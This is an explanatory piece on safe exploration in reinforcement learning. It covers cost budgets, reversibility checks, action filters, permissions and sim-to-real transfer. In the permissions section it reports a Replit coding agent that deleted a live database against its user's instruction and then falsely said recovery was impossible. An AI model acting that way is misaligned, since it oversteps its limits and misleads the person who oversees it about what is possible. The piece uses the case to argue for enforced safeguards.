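The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty, λ, during training. The agent maximises reward − λ × cost, and after each round the method raises λ if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below. Suppose the limit is 25 and a robot has two routes. The fast one earns 20 points at a cost of 60, and the slow one earns 12 points at a cost of 15. The slow route scores higher once λ exceeds 8/45, or about 0.18.

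λ starts at zero, so the robot begins on the fast route and exceeds the limit by 35. If each update changes λ by 0.001 for every unit of excess, λ rises by 0.035 at a time and passes 0.18 after six updates. The robot then changes to the slow route. Its cost is now 10 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.01 an update, and after four updates the fast route is the better choice again.

The robot had to exceed the limit for λ to rise. With 30 episodes between updates, the first six updates alone would involve 10,800 units of cost. The example also shows why the simple method can swing back and forth across the limit. A later version, PID-Lagrangian, damps these swings with a standard technique from control engineering. It adjusts λ based on the current excess and how fast that excess is changing, as well as the total excess so far.

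### How well cost limits worked in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues tested these methods on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated worlds in which a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. The three robots are Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo. The layout changes every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe path. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the researchers set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

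The table averages results over the 18 worlds that contain hazards. Scores are scaled so that 1 is the result of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that ignores the costs. TRPO is a similar algorithm, and CPO is an earlier method meant to enforce the limit by calculation at every update.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over the cost limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
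| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian versions ended up close to the limit but lost two thirds or more of the reward. They did worst on Doggo, scoring 0.00 and 0.05. Ordinary PPO taught that robot to walk, so the difficulty was learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time.

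An agent that kept to this limit perfectly could still do a great deal of harm while learning. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, so an average of 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000 would add up to 250,000. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the cost per step over all of training for this reason, but *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) finds that many later benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. A method can look safe by that measure even if it did a lot of damage during training. Other benchmarks, including *GUARD* (2023), have been built on Safety Gym.

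### Starting strict and relaxing later

A cost limit of 25 is the same in every episode, but the agent is most dangerous at the start of training, when it knows least. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces Simmer, a method that starts with a tight budget and loosens it as the agent learns. On Safety Gym, Simmer raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. A more elaborate version raises the budget when recent costs are comfortably low and cuts it when they are too high.

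In Simmer, Sootla and colleagues also add the agent's remaining budget to the state. For example, a robot with a budget of 25 might have two safe routes that cross in the middle. The first uses 20 before the crossing and 5 after it, and the second uses 5 before and 20 after. A robot that starts on the first route and switches to the second could use 40, and an ordinary policy cannot prevent this because the crossing looks the same whichever way the robot arrived. When the state includes the remaining budget, a robot that reaches the crossing with 5 left can learn to choose differently from one with 20 left.

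Simmer combined with PID-Lagrangian earned about as much reward on Safety Gym as PID-Lagrangian alone, generally with less unsafe behavior both during and after training. The combination needed more training data because the agent in effect learned a series of policies for different budgets. In a separate pendulum swing-up test, Simmer greatly reduced the number of attempts that broke the limit, but some violations remained at the very start of training. Sootla and colleagues consider an initial burst of violations inevitable for an agent that starts with no model of its world and no safe policy.

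A method with a fallback policy can use it to keep a cost budget from running out. SOOPER, a recent algorithm, does this by tracking the budget against its fallback policy.

### What a budget can miss

As helicopter B showed, a limit on average cost can conceal rare disasters. Under Safety Gym's limit of 25 per episode, an agent could behave perfectly in 39 episodes out of 40 and spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in danger, since its average would be 1,000/40 = 25. Over a training run's 10,000 episodes, 250 would be disastrous. Ray and colleagues note that a constrained MDP can also limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. In this example, half of the worst 5% are disasters, so they would average 500 and the agent would exceed the limit. The designers still have to choose what percentage of episodes to include.

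Reward budgets have a similar difficulty with large losses. Conservative UCB can make its first trial after nine rounds only because an option's average reward cannot fall below zero. If an untested option might lose 1,000 points, the agent has to count the trial as a loss of 1,000.45. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget, so the agent needs 20,009 of them before it can try the option. If nobody can put a limit on the loss, the agent can never build up enough budget for the trial.

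The budget also covers only the harms that someone has chosen to count. In one of Safety Gym's easier worlds, a vase stands in the robot's way, but the cost function ignores it, so the robot can knock it over without using any of its budget. Critics therefore argue that constrained methods take the problem of stating what people want and merely move it from the reward function to the cost function.

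Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They also conjecture that costs will carry over better between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This is a reasonable case for keeping rewards and costs separate. However, learning from human judgements does not help with harms that none of the people giving them thought of, or that the robot's sensors cannot detect.

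Budgets that depend on a baseline need evidence that the baseline is acceptable. Wu and colleagues show that the agent can estimate the baseline's average reward as it goes, and loses little by doing so. Li and colleagues extract the baseline itself from recordings of somebody else's safe behaviour. The number of recordings their proof requires grows quickly as episodes get longer and as the permitted gap shrinks. Their tests used 5,000 and 8,000 recorded episodes for a world with only five states. Before an agent could use this method on a new kind of task, somebody would have to perform the task safely thousands of times.

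### When running out ends the run

What happens when the budget runs out matters as much as its size. Conservative UCB returns to the baseline and keeps running. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) instead studies agents whose rewards and losses change their budget directly, and whose run ends when nothing is left. These agents know the odds and are planning rather than exploring, but the same stopping rule would create the same incentive for an exploring agent that has nearly run out of resources.

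In one example, an assistant chooses between two answers to a user whose remaining goodwill is worth 10 points. A moderate answer gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 with probability 0.1, for an average gain of 7. A more extreme answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 but loses 100 with probability 0.05, for an average gain of 4.5, so the moderate answer is better for the user.

But the assistant has only 10 points to lose. If this is the last exchange, its own averages are

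- moderate: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8
- extreme: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9

and it picks the extreme answer. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million would change nothing, because the assistant still could not lose more than 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare this to limited liability, which lets a company's owners leave its remaining debts to others. They show that extra reward for a safer outcome can sometimes correct the choice, provided that there is a safe action whose possible outcomes do not overlap with those of the dangerous one.

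The effect depends on how much time is left. An agent with a small budget and many rounds left has a lot to lose by stopping early, so it becomes more cautious than its owner would want. With few rounds left, it gambles. Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player starts with $1. Each round, the player chooses between a sure gain of $1 and an even chance of winning or losing $10. Bankruptcy ends the game. With three rounds, a player who gambles first ends with an average of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for one who takes the sure dollar first. With ten rounds, taking the sure dollar first is better.

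Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the game to three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). All three models gambled in the three-round game and took the sure dollar in the ten-round game when they had time to think. When told to answer quickly, they took the sure dollar even in the three-round game. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The models had also been told to maximise their expected returns, so gambling was the correct answer to the question as posed.

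An exploration budget can avoid this incentive if it deducts the full possible loss before the agent acts, and if the agent returns to its baseline policy when the budget runs out instead of ending the run. Conservative UCB does both, but only because its baseline is always available and safe. An agent flying a helicopter may have no safe baseline to return to if its budget runs out halfway through a flip.

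## How can exploration be confined to places where mistakes can be undone?

Before an agent starts a flip, it should check that it can recover, because its budget may run out halfway through. Bounded exploration requires this check before every trial and lets the agent try anything that keeps it where it can recover. Researchers set the boundary in two main ways. They either test whether the agent could probably get back from wherever it might be, or start with places known to be safe and gradually add to them.

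### Requiring a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel take an ordinary exploration rule, such as R-max, and restrict it to δ-safe policies, the ones that keep a way home open. Write S_T for the agent's state when the recall comes. There must then be a return policy for which

P(the return policy gets the agent home from S_T) ≥ δ.

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about what kind of world it is in.

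In one small test world, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. Moving east would reveal much of the map, but the way back runs through a square whose height the agent has not seen. Four of the five possible heights leave the route open, so the chance of return is 80%. An agent with δ set to 1 stays where it is, because that setting requires return to be certain.

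Moldovan and Abbeel show that listing the safe states and forbidding the rest does not always work, because the danger can depend on how often the agent does something. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing at each crossing. One trip out and back succeeds with probability 0.99², or about 98%, but ten trips succeed with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the required probability of success, δ, is 0.95, one trip is acceptable but ten are not, even though they use the same bridge.

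Finding the best δ-safe policy exactly is computationally hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a huge class of problems for which no fast method is known. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an environment for the agent. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. Each condition becomes a stage on the agent's way home with three gates, and a gate opens only if its variable has the right value. The agent does not know the values and treats every combination as equally likely; with 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. It has some chance of getting home only if at least one combination opens a gate at every stage, so a method that answers the safety question also solves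 the puzzle.

Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter test that is quick to compute. It replaces the many possible worlds with a single average one and deducts a penalty for every step whose outcome is uncertain. It then finds the best policy for returning, and after that the best exploration policy that keeps the return likely enough. The penalty is larger than necessary. In the example above, it doubles the 20% risk to 40%, so the agent moves east only if its designers would accept a 60% chance of return.

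Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover that explored a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could get trapped in a steep-sided crater. They measured learning by how much the entropy, or uncertainty, of the rover's height map fell.

| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
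|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even under the strictest rule in the table, a rover learned more than twice as much. A version that used the average world without the penalty did as badly as the unrestricted rover, even with δ at 0.98.

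The 70% setting learned the most, but few operators would accept a 30% chance of losing a rover. The percentages also apply to each decision, not the whole trip. The algorithm plans again after every step, with its current position as the new home, so small risks can add up over 15,000 steps.

### Growing a safe set

The simulated rover started with a rough satellite map. An agent without one has to judge untried places by the places it has visited. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, gives every state a safety score that must not fall below a threshold h. The agent does not know the scores beforehand, but it can take noisy measurements as it goes. SafeMDP also assumes that the score is smooth, changing by at most L for each unit of distance. It certifies a new state s if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

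l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where l(s′) is the lowest plausible score at s′ and d is the distance between the two states.

Suppose the score is at least 5 where the agent stands, changes by at most 2 per metre, and must not fall below 1. The agent can move up to 2 metres, because the score at that distance can't be lower than 5 − 2 × 2 = 1. If it then finds a score of at least 4 there, it can safely move up to another 1.5 metres. If the score is only 1, it can go no further in that direction.

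The figure of 5 comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects nearby points to have similar scores. From the measurements so far, it calculates an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every point, including points the agent has never visited. The lowest plausible score is

l = μ − √β × σ,

where the designers choose β to set the level of caution. With μ at 6, σ at 0.5 and √β at 2, the lower bound is 5. If the agent measures the same spot again until σ halves, the bound rises to 5.5 and the agent's reach grows from 2 metres to 2.25. It has enlarged its safe set without going anywhere new.

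SafeMDP repeats four steps:

1. Certify every state that passes the smoothness test.
2. Keep only those that the agent can reach from its previous safe set, and from which it can return through certified states.
3. Among these, find the states where a good measurement would certify something new.
4. Travel to the most uncertain of them by the shortest certified path, take a measurement and update the Gaussian process.

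If the assumptions hold, SafeMDP avoids unsafe states with a probability the designers choose, and in finite time it explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The third step makes a large practical difference. In the Martian crater test, a version that only measured the most uncertain safe state covered far less ground than the full method in the same number of iterations.

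That test was far less cautious than the proof requires. In the proof, β includes the term 300 × γ × log³(t/p), where t is the number of measurements, p is the accepted probability of failure and γ reflects how much the measurements could reveal. With 100 measurements, p at 5% and γ as low as 1, the lower bound would be more than 360 standard deviations below the estimate, and the rover would hardly move. The researchers fixed β at 2, which puts the bound 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate. A normally distributed score falls below such a bound about 8% of the time. They allowed for some error by limiting the rover to 25-degree slopes when it could climb 30. However, the rover's clean record on one map does not demonstrate the theorem.

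SafeMDP also assumes that the agent knows where each action leads and has to learn only which places are safe. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, drop this assumption and combine the two forms of bounded exploration. They count a state as safe if the agent can get back from it to the starting region, and they apply the smoothness rule to the effects of actions. Suppose the agent knows where one action took it and is considering an action that differs by 0.2, from a place 0.5 away. If the outcome changes by at most 1 per unit of place and 2 per unit of action, the new outcome lies in a circle of radius 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9 around the old one. Each past action gives another circle, and the true outcome must lie where they all overlap. The agent may act if the whole overlap is inside the safe set. This guarantee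 is certain if the smoothness limits are correct and the world contains no randomness.

### Faster computation and more realistic worlds

The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace Gaussian processes with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their algorithm keeps running totals for each cell of the map and updates only the cells near the latest measurement, so each update takes the same time however much data it has collected.

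They compared it with an earlier Gaussian-process method on Martian terrain, one sixth of which was too steep to be safe. The new algorithm's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 for the older method. It never entered unsafe ground, while the older method did so once. However, the new algorithm expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations. This trade-off suits a rover with a weak processor, but not a machine whose trials are expensive.

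A map of safe cells is no use for a robot arm or a race car, whose positions and speeds vary continuously and whose dynamics the agent has to learn. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore grows a set of safe policies instead of safe places. The agent keeps a range of plausible models of the world, and a policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the limit under the worst of them. The agent picks the safe policy that will take it through the situations it knows least about. Each trial narrows the range of models, so more policies count as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring for its own sake and pursues reward.

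With Gaussian-process models, ActSafe explored two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, for ten episodes each without breaking the safety limits. A version that relied only on its best-guess model broke the limits, as did an explorer with no safety rule. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward. For robots that steer by camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Because these networks start untrained, the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After that, it still broke the limits sometimes, but far less than the other methods did.

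Checking a policy against every plausible model is usually impossible, and practical versions of such methods rely on approximations that the proofs do not cover. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead sample a finite number of models at random and require the policy to satisfy a slightly stricter limit in all of them. With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the true one, and the stricter limit allows for the remaining difference. They also change exploration so that the agent pursues reward from the beginning, but only with policies expected to yield a minimum amount of new information. Exploration ends when no safe policy meets that minimum.

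The proof can require a very large number of sampled models. Under its formula, 95% confidence takes roughly 3 × exp(k × n) models, where n is the number of quantities that describe the state and k depends on how unpredictable the world is. If k is 1.5, four quantities require about 1,200 models and eight require about 490,000. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. They tested the approach on a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second, using a group of neural networks first trained on recorded drives. Over three runs, the car earned more reward than its starting policy and stayed within its limit on energy lost in collisions. A version that relied on the networks' average estimate hit the obstacle harder during training.

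Random disturbances such as wind can make the same action safe on one run and unsafe on the next. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) have the agent learn together where the system tends to go, how likely it is to be in the safe region, and how likely it is to finish somewhere that allows a reset. They note that operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only early on, before irreversible reactions take place.

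In their simulated test, a vehicle had to stay inside a square and finish near its centre despite turbulence. The procedure ran for 1,000 iterations in under 32 minutes. When the researchers tolerated a 10% chance of being outside the safe region, the vehicle tried only a narrow range of manoeuvres and learned little about the others. Its mean squared error in predicting their safety was 0.70, compared with 0.002 when it explored without limits. The 10% limit also applies to each moment separately, so the method could meet it even if every run left the safe region once, with a different tenth of the runs outside at each of ten moments.

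### Action filters and operating ranges

Experts can sometimes specify where exploration is safe. In an earlier version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel note that experienced pilots can specify ranges of position, speed and tilt from which a helicopter would land safely if its controls shut down. The agent may then explore freely inside those ranges, but something has to keep it from leaving them.

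An action filter does this by checking each action just before the machine carries it out. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a filter that changes an unsafe action as little as possible. It uses past data to learn g, the effect of the action on some safety reading over the next time step. If the current reading is c, the limit is C and the agent proposes action a, the filter carries out

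a − g × max(0, c + g·a − C) / (g·g).

Suppose a server room is at 26 °C and has a limit of 27 °C. The agent proposes to reduce cooling by 4 units, and each unit raises the temperature by 0.5 °C. The predicted temperature is 28 °C, which is 1 °C over the limit, so the filter subtracts 0.5 × 1/0.25 = 2 units from the reduction. The remaining 2 units bring the room to exactly 27 °C. If the agent had proposed a reduction of 1 unit, the filter would not have changed it.

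Because g depends on the state, this kind of filter can learn that thrust has the opposite effect on an inverted helicopter, which the fixed rule "near the ground, add thrust" misses. But the filter predicts only one step ahead, so it suits systems in which a single correction can keep the reading within its limit. One correction is not enough for a helicopter that is already falling too fast. Dalal and colleagues allow for momentum by setting the filter's limit some distance inside the real one.

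They tested the filter in four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within boundaries. Over ten training runs of each task, the agent with the filter never crossed a boundary, and it also learned faster. Penalising the agent for going near the boundaries did not prevent violations. The count of zero crossings excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions used to collect the filter's data for each task. Those episodes ended whenever the object crossed a boundary. Filters can also make exploration arbitrarily bad, according to As and colleagues, because the learning algorithm proposes actions without planning around the limits.

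Dalal and colleagues, who used data-centre cooling as one of their motivating cases, describe a common arrangement in which operators set a temperature cap below the real limit and a simpler, less efficient controller takes over whenever the temperature reaches that cap. Google introduced AI control of its data-centre cooling in stages. In 2016, DeepMind announced that its software had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%, but people still reviewed its recommendations and carried them out. By 2018, the software was adjusting the equipment itself every five minutes. DeepMind kept it to a deliberately narrow operating range, a separate local system checked each instruction, and operators could take back control at any time. The company reported energy savings of about 30%.

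The same year, Lazic and colleagues at Google described a controller that did explore on a live server floor, in *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*. It varied its settings at random within a safe range and learned to regulate the temperature in a few hours. Luo and colleagues (2022) later reported savings of about 9% and 13% in trials at two facilities outside Google, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*.

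### Permissions, staging copies and undo

For a software agent, the counterpart of an operating range is a set of permissions. Under the rule engineers call least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that writes a sales report needs to read the sales table, but not to change it or open the payroll files. If its login allows only reading, its mistakes can't damage the data.

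An agent that has to make changes can work on a staging copy, a duplicate of the real system where errors have no lasting effect. A person or an automatic test then checks the result before it goes live. This protects the live system only if the sandbox keeps the agent from acting outside the copy. Version control keeps every earlier state of the code, and snapshots do the same for a database, so changes that reach the live system can also be undone.

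An accident in July 2025 shows what can happen without these limits. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It wrote that he could not restore the data, but he tried a rollback and it worked.

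The agent did not need permission to delete live records in order to build the application. Removing that permission would have been safer than relying on Lemkin's instruction, which nothing enforced. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a planning mode in which the agent could discuss the code without changing it.

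The rollback was a return policy in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense, but the agent could not have relied on it, because it had reported that there was no way back. Backups also help only for a limited time. If a company takes hourly snapshots and keeps them for seven days, it can lose up to an hour of work after an accident it notices at once, but it may have no clean copy left if it takes ten days to notice. Moldovan and Abbeel's method can also require that the agent be able to return within a fixed time, a stricter condition that suits this case. The agent must also not have permission to delete the snapshots.

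### Where the boundary fails

Every method that grows a safe set needs a safe starting point. SafeMDP requires at least one state known to be safe, and ActSafe requires at least one safe policy. Designers may get this starting point from a simulator, recorded data or an expert's demonstration, which the agent then varies slightly. If the starting point is not safe, the safety guarantee does not hold, even for the first trial.

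The designer also has to supply the smoothness limit, and may get it wrong. In the earlier example, the agent moved 2 metres because it assumed that the score could fall by at most 2 per metre. If the true figure is 3, the score after 2 metres could be 5 − 6 = −1, well below the threshold of 1. A designer who assumes 4 per metre to be careful will halve the agent's reach to 1 metre. At a cliff edge no figure is large enough, and *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* acknowledges that nobody can ensure safety without prior knowledge if the score can jump.

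A small change to a computer command can make it far more destructive. On many systems, `rm -rf build/*` empties a folder called "build". With one extra space, `rm -rf build /*` deletes the folder and then everything else on the machine that the agent has permission to delete. An agent can't learn from running the first command whether the similar-looking second one is safe. Permissions and snapshots are a better basis for limiting software agents than a safe set that grows by small steps, because they don't depend on similarity between commands.

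Even where smoothness holds, an agent that never leaves its safe set can't cross an unsafe gap. Suppose the score falls to 0.5 in a narrow dip and rises to 8 beyond it. An agent with a threshold of 1 will never get past the dip. It could cross if the threshold were 0, but only in steps of 25 centimetres, because a score of 0.5 that can fall by 2 per metre might reach zero in that distance. Vignola and colleagues note that safe policies can form separate islands in the same way, and their guarantee covers only the best policy on the island where the agent starts. Designers with good reason to keep the threshold at 1 will have to supply a second safe starting point beyond the dip.

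Some digital actions can't be undone once they take effect. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't make a customer forget an email or be sure that nobody copied a password its agent published. Some email services let users "undo" a message by waiting a few seconds before sending it. A company can hold its agent's messages and payments for longer, until a person approves them, but this also delays what the agent can learn from sending them. For example, the agent can't find out which wording persuades customers to reply until its messages are sent.

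## How much of the exploration can be done in simulation?

An agent can't undo a sent email or a helicopter crash in the real world, but in a simulator these do no harm, and restarting the program restores everything. Practice is also much faster in simulation. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) ran 200 million simulated training steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. A real helicopter executing ten commands a second would need 231 days of continuous flight to take as many steps.

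The drawback of simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a simulator and the real world behave. A policy that is safe in the simulator may be dangerous outside it.

### What a small modelling error costs

Suppose that for every state and action, the probability the simulator gives to any outcome, or group of outcomes, is within ε of the real probability. The extra accident risk follows in four steps:

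1. Start a simulated run and a real run in the same state, and let the same policy control both.
2. Because the probabilities differ by at most ε, one can match up the random events in the two runs so that they separate on any given step with probability at most ε.
3. Over H steps, the probability that the runs ever separate is therefore at most H × ε.
4. If they never separate, an accident happens in both runs or in neither.

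This gives

P(accident in reality) ≤ P(accident in simulation) + H × ε.

If ε is 0.0001 and H is 1,000, the second term is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A policy that crashes in 1% of simulated flights could then crash in up to 11% of real ones. For the helicopter, 1,000 steps is only 100 seconds of flight.

Total cost can rise faster, because a run that goes wrong early may add cost at every later step. By step t, the runs have separated with probability at most t × ε. If ε is 0.0001 and each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the expected extra cost over 1,000 steps is at most 0.0001 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000), or about 50, which is twice the limit of 25 in Safety Gym.

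The simulator's error matters only in states the policy reaches. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a version of the bound that averages the error over the states the policy visits in simulation. A flight simulator that is very inaccurate near the ground can therefore still be good enough for a policy that stays at 100 metres.

For most machines, this way of measuring error is too strict. If a simulator predicts that the helicopter will be at 100.00 metres and it ends up at 100.01, the states differ, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. Roboticists usually care more about how far the prediction is from the result.

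### Randomising the simulator

Designers rarely know a machine's exact mass, friction or motor strength. Domain randomisation therefore trains the policy in many simulators, each with different values, so the policy has to work across the whole range. A four-legged robot might practise on floors from icy to rubbery.

Training a policy across varied simulations makes it more robust, but doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose half the simulated floors are dry and half are icy, and a policy incurs a cost of 10 on dry floors and 40 on icy ones. The average is 25, which meets a limit of 25. If the real floor is icy, the robot will exceed the limit by 15 every time.

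In a three-state example from As and colleagues, domain randomisation fails even though every simulator is almost right. The agent makes one choice, which leads either to a state that gives both reward and cost forever or to one that gives neither. In every simulator, action A leads to the costly state with probability 51% and action B with probability 50%. The real probabilities are 52% and 51%. If the limit allows a 51% chance of reaching the costly state, the agent picks A, because A earns more reward and meets the limit in every simulator, but in reality A exceeds the limit by one percentage point. The example shows that meeting the limit in every simulator doesn't guarantee meeting it in reality, but an excess this small doesn't show that the method is reckless.

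### Plasma control on real hardware

Training in simulation has had an impressive success in nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped device that holds a very hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in simulation to command all 19 control coils of TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland.

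They took three precautions against the sim-to-real gap. They gave the simulator realistic delays, sensor noise and voltage errors. They varied the plasma's pressure, resistivity and current profile over ranges estimated from experiments. They also ended a simulated run and penalised the policy whenever the plasma reached conditions in which they knew the simulator was unreliable, so the policy learned to avoid those conditions.

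In each real experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the policy, which issued 10,000 commands a second without further training. In the first test, the policy had to raise the plasma's current, then stretch the plasma, move it and shut it down safely. Its typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes in current and 0.75 centimetres in shape, within the researchers' acceptable limits of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. In another experiment, the policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

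The bound above would have given little reason to expect this. The first test took about 9,000 commands, so even with ε at 0.0001 the bound would allow an extra accident risk of 90 percentage points. But the bound assumes that any difference between simulator and reality could cause an accident, whereas a controller that measures the plasma after every command can correct many small deviations before they grow.

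Researchers have since used the approach on other tokamaks. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes successful tests on a tokamak in the United States, including in a high-performance mode. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers work on a Chinese machine where vertical drift of the plasma can threaten the vessel's structure. Of 251 recent discharges, 95 ended in a disruption, and vertical drift caused 77% of these.

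The simulator-trained policy kept the plasma stable in more than ten discharges. In seven representative discharges, its error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the existing controller's, and the policy used the coils less. The result covers only the periods when the policy was in control, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier disruption rate.

Controllers for more of the plasma's properties are still being tested in simulation. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy that controls stored energy and the twist of the magnetic field together. It coped with biased measurements and a changed physics model, but only in simulated tests.

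### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Degrave and colleagues could tell their policy where the simulator was unreliable because they already knew. SPiDR, the algorithm from As and colleagues, estimates this automatically. It rests on a bound that measures error as a distance:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γ × L / (1 − γ)) × D.

Here D is the average distance between the simulated and real next states, L is the most that future cost can change per unit of distance, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, L at 2 per metre and D at 1 centimetre, the second term is 99 × 2 × 0.01, or about 2. The policy's cost in simulation would have to be about 2 below the limit to guarantee that the policy meets the limit in reality.

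Calculating D requires real data, so SPiDR uses a substitute. At each step, it runs the same action in several simulators with different physical settings and adds λ × v to the cost, where v is the variance of the simulators' predictions and λ is a weight the designers choose.

Suppose a model car brakes, and four simulators predict that it will stop after 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. The variance is 0.005, so with λ at 10 the action incurs an extra penalty of 0.05. If the car brakes in the middle of a sharp turn, the predictions might be 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4 metres. The variance is then 0.08 and the extra penalty is 0.8. The agent learns to avoid manoeuvres whose results depend heavily on details the designers don't know.

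As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the limit in simulation with a large enough penalty will also meet it in reality. Their proof that the variance can serve as this penalty assumes that the real world is close to the average of the randomised simulators and that the simulators are not too different from one another. The future cost must also change smoothly from state to state, which rules out cliff edges.

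The assumption about the real world is the hardest to check. If every simulator omits the same patch of oil, they will all make similar predictions there, so the penalty will be small despite the danger.

SPiDR did well on real machines even with an incomplete simulator. As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, then ran five real trials with the car and ten with the robot. SPiDR met the cost limit on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. Domain randomisation also earned less reward with the car, which often drove too fast and overshot its target. Under a rival method designed for robustness, the robot followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while under SPiDR it completed every trial. So few trials reveal little about rare accidents.

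The penalty remains even if the real world is easy to predict. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, criticise methods that plan for the worst case as too conservative. Their agent starts cautiously in the real world, uses its first experiences to work out which kind of environment it is in, and accepts more risk as its estimate improves. This moves part of the learning back into the real world, where the agent has to be safe from its first step.

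### Keeping to actions the real robot can take

SPiDR penalizes uncertain actions. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) instead keep the agent close to actions it has learned from real data. They show why this is needed with a five-state world in which the simulator's shortest path to the goal crosses a state that the robot can't leave in reality.

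Suppose the safe route takes three steps and the shortcut takes two, and the reward for reaching the goal shrinks by 10% with each step.

| Route | Value in the simulator | Value in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route, three steps | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Shortcut, two steps | 0.81 | 0 |

If a simulator wrongly shows a dangerous shortcut as safe, an agent trained in it will learn to take the shortcut, because it looks better than the alternatives. This happens even if the simulator is perfect everywhere else. More training won't help, since every simulated trip through the shortcut succeeds.

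The SCORE method starts with a base policy that imitates recordings of a person operating the real robot. The base policy turns random numbers into actions the person might have taken, and different numbers produce different actions. SCORE freezes this policy and uses the simulator only to learn which numbers to feed it. In the five-state world, if the person never took the shortcut, the base policy can't produce it and SCORE can't learn it.

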